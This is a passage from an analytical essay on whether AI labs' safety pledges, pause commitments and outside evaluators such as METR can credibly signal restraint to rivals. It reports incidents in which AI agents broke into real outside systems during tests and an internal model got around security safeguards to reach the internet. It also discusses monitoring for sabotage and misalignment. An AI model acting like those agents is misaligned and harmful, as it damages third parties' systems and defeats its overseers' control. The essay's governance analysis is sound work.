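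Anthropic has changed this definition twice since February. In version 3.0, the threshold was compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April the company clarified that "progress" meant progress in what AI can do, because some readers had taken it to mean researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if the overall pace was constant or slowing, even if AI tools were making that pace dramatically faster than it would be without them. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, and that in such a case progress might just continue at the same rate.

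That reasoning is sensible, but the July change also made the threshold harder to cross when Anthropic was close to it. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the unpublished figures imply a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold, but with a margin that small, the outcome can depend on who judges it.

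On 10 November 2026, in an amended prospectus for investors, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in its current models. The day before, it had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not qualify. Zinner points out that there is a case for relying on forecasts. Faster progress shows up in benchmarks only after the research behind it has finished, so a lab that waited for proof might act too late. But Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts confidential, so its rivals cannot check them.

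The prospectus also says that Anthropic is still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. If its next model is highly capable, Anthropic would have to delay only if it leads its competitors or if everyone is being careful. If it has a close competitor and any competitor is careless, neither condition is met, and Anthropic could pass the point that its own policy associates with runaway acceleration without having to delay.

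Anthropic would still have other duties. It plans to do ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of sabotage, and test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. These measures take money and staff, and could slow its research somewhat. But Anthropic would want many of them for its own protection, and none limits how fast it may train a stronger model.

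### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a plainer promise to stop. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

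This halt applies whatever rivals are doing, but OpenAI can end it by writing the missing standard. OpenAI had not yet written one when it published the framework, and it expected to update the text before any of its models reached the Critical level. Depending on how strict the standard is, developing and meeting it could delay the company by anything from a few days to many months.

The threshold for self-improvement is also high. OpenAI would reach it by building an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, or by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustaining that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI could produce about three more generations before it met the second condition and had to halt.

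OpenAI's competitor clause works in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. Anthropic takes on extra duties when its rivals are careful or far behind, whereas OpenAI may relax its requirements when a rival is careless. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that area of risk, on these conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did;
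- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it remains more protective than the other developer, and shares information to support this claim.

The conditions have some value to a rival. OpenAI can't use the clause merely because it fears what someone else may do, and it can't secretly lower its safeguards without breaking its word. The clause prevents a race to the bottom among the labs that adopt it, but a lab without it can still lead the others to lower their safeguards. Suppose every lab had the clause and safeguards that scored 8 out of 10. None could cut its safeguards first, so all would stay at 8. But if one lab lacked the clause and released a dangerous model with safeguards of 2, the others could all drop to 3, provided they judged that this added little to the danger.

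In 2026, OpenAI's model Astra came close to the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that on 18 August the company announced it was rewriting the framework, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. The company also paused its largest planned training run of one kind.

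Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. The 2025 text permits release if the safeguards meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI was setting that standard when it had a finished or nearly finished product to release, which is when a lab has most to gain from a lenient one.

OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. If a lab had a fixed supply of chips and monitored everything, a training run that would have taken 100 days would take 120. This is a real sacrifice of speed, though OpenAI also had its own reason to make it, because it had just lost control of a model during a test.

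The rewriting was unfinished at the end of September, when OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains models during research, monitors them when its staff use them, and protects them against misuse after release. Rivals can learn something useful from a description of current practices, but it does not commit OpenAI to keeping those practices when they become inconvenient.

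### The Seoul commitments and the other labs

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the same pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

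Players in a Stag Hunt need a joint promise like this because it means none of them has to move first. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the agreement included no penalty for ignoring it. Z.ai still had not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might adopt them only if other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic moved to much the same position when it revised its own framework in 2026.

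In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. Once a rival has released an equally capable model, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables anything, so Meta's duty to stop weakens as its competitors advance, even without a separate clause about competitors.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set numerical limits, such as aiming to release a model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders can check a number more easily than they can judge whether an argument is strong. But this limit concerns what a model tells its users, so xAI could meet it without slowing its training of new models.

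### What would a breach cost?

In Patell and Guest's model, a promise binds the sender only if the sender would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking the promise. The labs' frameworks provide for investigations and corrective action, but set no fixed penalty. Employees can report breaches, and Anthropic promises to protect those who do. Losing staff or customers might hurt a lab badly, but customers who want the most capable model may not punish a company for releasing it too early.

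California law adds a fine of up to $1 million for a violation, which is tiny for companies of this size. The law may not cover the most demanding promises. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. The document has no competitor clause, but it does not explicitly promise to halt development at a Critical threshold. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and likewise addresses legal requirements elsewhere.

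A lab can also avoid a breach by changing the text. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so rivals may have no warning. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, most with minor changes. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or an appointee decides. The company's leadership chooses the group's members and can act without them, although the board can reverse a decision. After a material change to the legal framework, OpenAI has up to 30 days to publish the change and its reasons for it.

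A promise hardly constrains a lab that can withdraw it the day before it falls due. Critics do notice when a lab rewrites a promise, and its next one may be harder to believe. But in February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and in November it went public at one of the highest valuations in the world, so investors don't seem to have minded much.

### Did the revision destroy the policy's value?

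Anthropic defends its record partly by pointing to what its first policy achieved. The policy's deadlines pushed the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such documents. GovAI agrees that the frameworks served as a foundation for regulation. These results did not require an unbreakable promise to pause, but they also do not show that a rival slowed down because it believed Anthropic. A company may copy a competitor's framework to satisfy regulators or attract staff and still race as before.

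The defenders also argue that a careful lab can do more good with promises it is able to keep. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he would have the whole world pause if it were up to him, but was less sure about a partial pause. Anthropic now relies more on public goals, which it doesn't treat as binding but promises to grade itself on. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one of them in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards. This is evidence of competence and effort, but only weak evidence of restraint, because the system protects Anthropic's products and did not reduce its lead.

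Critics reply that a promise is worth having only if it holds when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that happened. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who doubts the company's strategy, allows in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage. But he says that at other times it doesn't, and that its motives are often unclear because circumstances left it little choice. He also considers even the industry's best safety practices badly inadequate. If he is right, getting rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices does too little good to justify spurring them to build stronger models.

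A rival should have lost less trust in Anthropic if it thinks a sincere lab would probably have dropped the promise too. Suppose the rival had put the chance that Anthropic was sincere at 50 per cent, and the chance that an opportunist would drop the promise at 90 per cent. If it thinks a sincere lab had a 40 per cent chance of dropping the promise, its trust should fall to 31 per cent. If it thinks the collective action problem is so severe that this chance was 80 per cent, its trust should fall only to 47 per cent. Anthropic's argument supports the 80 per cent estimate, since few security seekers would stop alone while careless rivals overtook them. But the argument also implies that nobody should have put much faith in the original promise.

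The revision therefore damaged Anthropic's reputation for sincerity less than it damaged the policy's usefulness as reassurance. The earlier policy promised rivals restraint in all circumstances, however doubtful that promise was, but the revised one probably does not apply when Anthropic and a rival are closely matched. Amodei made a broader promise in November 2026. He called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise makes no exception for competition, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which rivals cannot observe.

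## Can rivals tell whether a pledge is being kept?

A rival could in principle observe much of what a lab does, such as how it guards its model weights or whether it is training a stronger model, though it can't observe what Anthropic's leaders believe. States can inspect each other's weapons. With enough inspection, each side would notice cheating at once and would no longer need to know whether the other was greedy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom agree to such inspection.

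Arms agreements can fail because inspectors see too much. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to allow enough inspection to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side a large advantage. Sometimes no amount of inspection meets both requirements, and the two sides go on arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

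After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had nothing to hide, but feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections it did allow never convinced the world that its weapons programmes were over, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the largest warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They rarely accepted inspectors, and only when they thought the inspectors would learn little beyond whether the limits were being kept.

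### How much detection is enough?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state notices it with probability τ. Success is worth *G* more to the cheat than being caught, and *S* is what the two sides together gain from the agreement, which the watching state can use to reward compliance. Leaving out the discount for delay, an agreement can hold if

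[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the largest reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose a lab's secret project has a 10 per cent chance of success, costs 0.5 and would bring a gain of 20. The right side is then 1.5. If the agreement is worth 5 to the lab, a detection chance of about 22 per cent is enough to deter the project. If it is worth 2, the chance must be about 72 per cent, and if it is worth only 1, even certain detection won't deter the project. Labs that gain little from mutual restraint therefore need far more intrusive checks than labs that gain a lot. Raising the chance of detection from 22 to 72 per cent might mean letting a competitor read training records, and the competitor might learn enough from them to do better by leaving the agreement.

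### What would inspectors learn from a lab?

Model weights and training methods are both secret, but they raise different problems. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. An inspector can check the security around the weights without taking a copy, although each extra person with access gives thieves another possible way in. Training methods are harder to protect during an inspection, because a competitor's engineer can't forget what they have read. They are also closer to what a rival would want to check. A lab's records of which experiments it ran, how much computing power each one used and how much the model improved would show whether the lab had slowed down, but they would also show a follower what works.

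Inspection is easier when a technology has few uses. Long-range rockets have few uses besides strategic strikes and space launches, so inspectors can examine them without seeing much else. Shipyards build every kind of vessel, so an inspector sent to count battleships would see other ships too. Katzke and Futerman think a government project to build superintelligence would be more like the rockets, because it would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. They argue that verification has worked in such conditions before. A commercial lab is more like the shipyard, since the same staff, chips and code can produce both its most dangerous model and its ordinary products.

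An article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and adds another difficulty. Some arms control agreements depend partly on each side accepting that the other is equally strong and that both are vulnerable. AI competitors may lack this reason for restraint if the race could end in a lasting monopoly. In the model, a monopoly raises *G*, so the labs would need more inspection just when a leaked secret would harm them most.

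### Why is it hard to prove that something isn't happening?

A lab can prove that it has a powerful model by letting people use it. To prove that it has no stronger one, it would have to account for all its computing power, including any it rents from others. Coe and Vaynman's model reflects this difference. In it, a state monitoring its rival never raises a false alarm but can miss cheating, so finding no cheating doesn't prove that the rival is honest.

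How reassuring a clean result is depends on how likely the check was to find a breach. Take a rival that initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab is keeping its pledge:

| Chance that the check would expose a breach | Rival's confidence after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 30% | 59% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

The security seeker in the earlier worked example needed to be two-thirds sure of its rival before it would hold back. One check that would expose half of all breaches is just enough to make it that sure, if it finds none.

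A lab may sincerely report a clean record and be wrong, because it can miss incidents in its own data. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real outside system. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering files for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious. The episode supports outside review, since preparing for it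 exposed the gap.

Rivals can gather some evidence without a lab's cooperation. They can use its released models and read about its data centres and chip contracts, much as navies once counted each other's battleships. But they can rarely tell from this evidence what the lab intends. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a dispute in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed conduct that he thought was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's call for a slower pace, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip team and heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that these were ordinary business and predated the call. The contracts are consistent with either account, because a lab that planned to slow down would still need chips to serve its customers.

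### What do published risk reports reveal?

Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows it to remove sensitive details from these reports, such as its training methods and the names of organisations it works with. Anyone, including competitors, can read the rest.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that severe, undetected misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is very unlikely. The report also discloses that in mid-July Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one, identified only as "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A competitor would want to know this because undisclosed models make a lab's lead harder to judge.

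Some of the disclosures are embarrassing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites one occasion when Anthropic trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour, and another when AI agents had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. A company that admits such things is more believable than one that reports only successes. Still, Anthropic chooses what goes into the public version, and a reader can't tell whether it has left out something worse. The public version is also mainly about the danger from existing models, so a rival learns much less from it about whether Anthropic is slowing down.

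### What did METR find when it checked?

An outside reviewer can read passages that a company withholds from the public and say whether the company's argument still holds. METR has done this for Anthropic several times. In its first review, METR (2025) received drafts with and without redactions, asked for further private evidence, and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, also drew on the unredacted text. METR found the evidence generally clear, though it wanted more analysis in places.

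METR's October 2026 review was less reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication.

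The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that relied on the public version alone would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring.

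In November METR published a deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time it had a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

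This illustrates Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the evidence that best showed how fast Anthropic was moving could also have helped its competitors move faster. METR's greater access made its judgement better informed, but outsiders had to take more of that judgement on trust. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it, so even full publication might not have settled the matter.

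Coe and Vaynman's model has only two players, so the state that inspects is also the rival. A third party can ease the trade-off by inspecting the secrets and telling the rival only its verdict. The rival then has to judge the inspector as well as the lab. If it thinks METR, as the inspector, would notice 90 per cent of breaches but would be willing and able to report only 60 per cent of those, the chance that a breach is reported is 54 per cent. A clean verdict would then raise the rival's confidence that the pledge is being kept from 50 to 68 per cent, compared with 91 per cent if it was sure METR would report everything it found.

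### Can evaluators work inside a lab?

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside a lab with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls such evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He wants them to check whether a lab keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. In October, it announced that a METR team had begun work and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also acting as evaluators (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

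EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. Sizov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing what was removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

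Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already argued in September that METR could not do this job. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff. He also considers METR too small, and points out that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

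Despite its close ties to Anthropic, METR criticised the company's risk report in October and disputed the company's view of its own research threshold in November, which partly answers the doubts about its independence. The objection that Anthropic can revoke the evaluators' authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. If Anthropic expelled METR, though, rivals would probably hear about it and could treat it as a warning, as a state would if a neighbour expelled weapons inspectors. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

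Access also isn't enough by itself. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators need suitable expertise, and that results are hard to compare when everyone tests differently. Results also depend on the software around a model, because good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. To repeat someone else's test, an evaluator may need the model's weights, which labs guard more closely than almost anything else.

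In a race between several labs, it would help if one evaluator worked in all of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is a small precedent. METR reports that, apart from exceptions it noted, none of the four withheld information that was important to its conclusions. A shared evaluator could tell each lab whether the others were keeping a common rule without revealing how they trained their models. But its staff would know the secrets of several competitors, so each lab would have to trust them not to leak.

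### What can a rival learn from a perplexity score?

A lab could also publish a number that tracks its progress. One candidate is perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts the next piece of text. To calculate perplexity, a developer gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next. If the passage has *N* pieces and the model gave them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

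perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

If a model gave three pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely continuations each time. A lower score is better, and a perfect model would score 1.

Rivals could use a score for how well a model predicts text to monitor each other's pace. Labs first train a language model on this task, so the scores of successive models on the same passages would show how quickly that part of the work was advancing. The scores would reveal little about how a lab had achieved the improvement, so the trade-off between transparency and security is milder than it is for training records.

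The score would be much less useful as proof of restraint. A model can do unusually well on passages it saw in training, and two labs' scores aren't directly comparable if their models divide text into different pieces. Later training with rewards can make a model much better at research or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A competitor would also need someone to confirm the score, which an embedded evaluator could do by running the test. Even a confirmed score would describe only the model the lab chose to measure, and the lab could have a stronger one.

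### Can staff reveal what companies don't?

Employees know things that never appear in a risk report, such as whether a pause stopped the research or only moved it to another team. Many of them also know people at competing labs. If staff would speak up about a broken pledge, their silence is some evidence that the company has kept it.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 made that evidence harder to interpret. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

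The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the case depends on confidential information. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a researcher may break a secrecy rule while trying to inform an evaluator. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for such rules, because a lab could not keep its training methods from competitors if every employee decided alone what to share. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, some of the researchers' former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. If so, rivals should find the silence of OpenAI's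 staff less reassuring than before. Clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would reduce this problem, which is one advantage of Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

A rival can also examine a company's past conduct. In July 2023, leading AI companies began making voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was only slightly above half.

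The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The researchers could give credit only for what companies had made public, and a company with excellent security may keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. A competitor therefore couldn't tell from a score of zero whether a company had broken its pledge or had kept it without publishing the evidence.

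The newer assessments have different gaps. METR's 2026 reviews use private evidence, which brings them closer to what companies do, but they mostly assess how dangerous the models are. A lab could pass such a review while developing models as fast as possible. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers more companies, and anyone can check its finding that Z.ai had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. But a lab gives up so little by publishing one that, even if Z.ai had done so on time, its rivals would have learned almost nothing about whether it was willing to slow down.

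## What happened when labs slowed down?

A lab that stops a training run or holds back a finished model gives up time that its rivals can use. Labs did this once in 2022 and several times in 2026. These episodes are the industry's nearest equivalent to the first round of Kydd's game.

### Anthropic's first Claude model

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it. That November OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and other technology companies hurried to bring out their own chatbots. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the public could already use similar products.

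In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner interpret the delay as a costly signal of restraint. Anthropic lost revenue for as long as it kept Claude off the market, a loss they class as an instalment cost. It also avoided starting a rush in which companies would cut corners. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious motive to flatter a competitor.

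Anthropic passed up the chance to own the first popular chatbot, which a greedy lab would have badly wanted. But it explained its decision publicly only when it was about to release Claude. A rival that heard about the model earlier could not have known how long Anthropic meant to wait, and might have assumed that a company less than two years old wasn't ready to serve millions of customers. The CSET study itself warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that signals sometimes confuse their recipients.

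OpenAI didn't wait, so the scramble came anyway. Anthropic may have delayed it by some months, since releasing Claude earlier could have started it sooner. That delay would be a benefit, but it didn't require any rival to believe in Anthropic's restraint.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Between July and November the two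 labs slowed parts of their work four times.

| Slowdown | What the lab held back | For how long | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | 1 September, after most of the work had resumed |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | 18 August |
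| OpenAI, autumn | Training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | About 26 September |
| Anthropic, winter | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | 30 November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's summer slowdown to the July incident and to early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from doing research tasks in which they could run code or use tools connected to the internet. It then let the tasks resume one at a time. Many tasks involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI was moving safety research to more secure systems first so that this research could restart sooner. Other research continued, as did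 work on products for customers, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't say how long the delays were. Two weeks is about 4 per cent of a year, and only part of the company's training stopped. Experts told Fortune, which published Forlini's article, that the computing used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company of this size, and spending it didn't help any competitor catch up.

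The pause matters more as a test of OpenAI's earlier promise. Forlini notes that OpenAI had never before paused development for safety, and that its framework had committed it to pause at the Critical threshold. It paused when it thought Astra might have reached that threshold, without waiting for proof. However, it let some of Astra's training continue under stricter controls, and it alone decided when the rest could resume.

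Anthropic paused some training and testing after the July incidents but did not disclose this until 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that some high-risk training environments were still on hold while staff reviewed them or updated the monitoring. Axios' earlier article, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, had contrasted OpenAI's announcement with a statement Anthropic made four days before it. Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. That statement is compatible with the later disclosure, because a lab can suspend some risky exercises without halting a model. But anyone who compared the two labs in late August would have underestimated Anthropic's caution.

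Anthropic also gave up some commercial work. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Nolan reports that these moves began in April, so they can't have been purely a response to the July incidents.

Neither lab seems to have paused because the other did. Anthropic began its pause soon after the July incidents, before OpenAI had announced anything, and kept it private until September, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have been responding to it. Anthropic did match OpenAI's disclosure. To Nolan, the two companies appear to be competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave.

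Outside experts welcomed the pauses but differed over what to ask for next. Toner, who has since left OpenAI's board, called its pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means that labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, wanted pacing that is predictable and verifiable across all frontier labs, instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

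Toner's version, in which a pause ends when the lab is satisfied, makes more sense for safety because nobody knows beforehand how long a problem will take to fix. But competitors can't predict how much they would lose by waiting too, so Adler's version is more useful to them.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the July incident, which convinced him that a group of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

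Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't want companies to stop training models, and he expects progress to feel fast even at the slower pace.

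Anthropic committed itself only to the first of his plan's three steps, admitting embedded evaluators, which made the company easier to monitor but did not slow it down. Limits on the rate of progress belong to the second step, in which companies in democratic countries coordinate. He wrote that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors that agree to hold back a product do risk breaking competition law. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

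A security seeker that didn't yet trust its rivals would behave this way, but a greedy lab could too, because it gives up very little by calling for a joint slowdown.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon made statements similar to his, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed independent auditors, safety evaluations and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. These measures are meant to make development safer, but a lab could adopt all of them without delaying the training of its next model.

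Nine days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared global standards. It also listed building an automated AI researcher, the technology whose speed had alarmed Amodei, first among the company's main goals. OpenAI would use the researcher to work on alignment while finding ways to keep people involved. A competitor who read the document would not have concluded that OpenAI was about to slow down. OpenAI could reply that it has no reason to give up the goal before its rivals do, and that an automated researcher might solve safety problems too.

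### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models on 20 September, the day before it published those goals, because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet. The public heard about the pause on about 26 September, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other cases of unexpected behaviour by its agents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, presented the pause as a new decision, although it was then about six days old.

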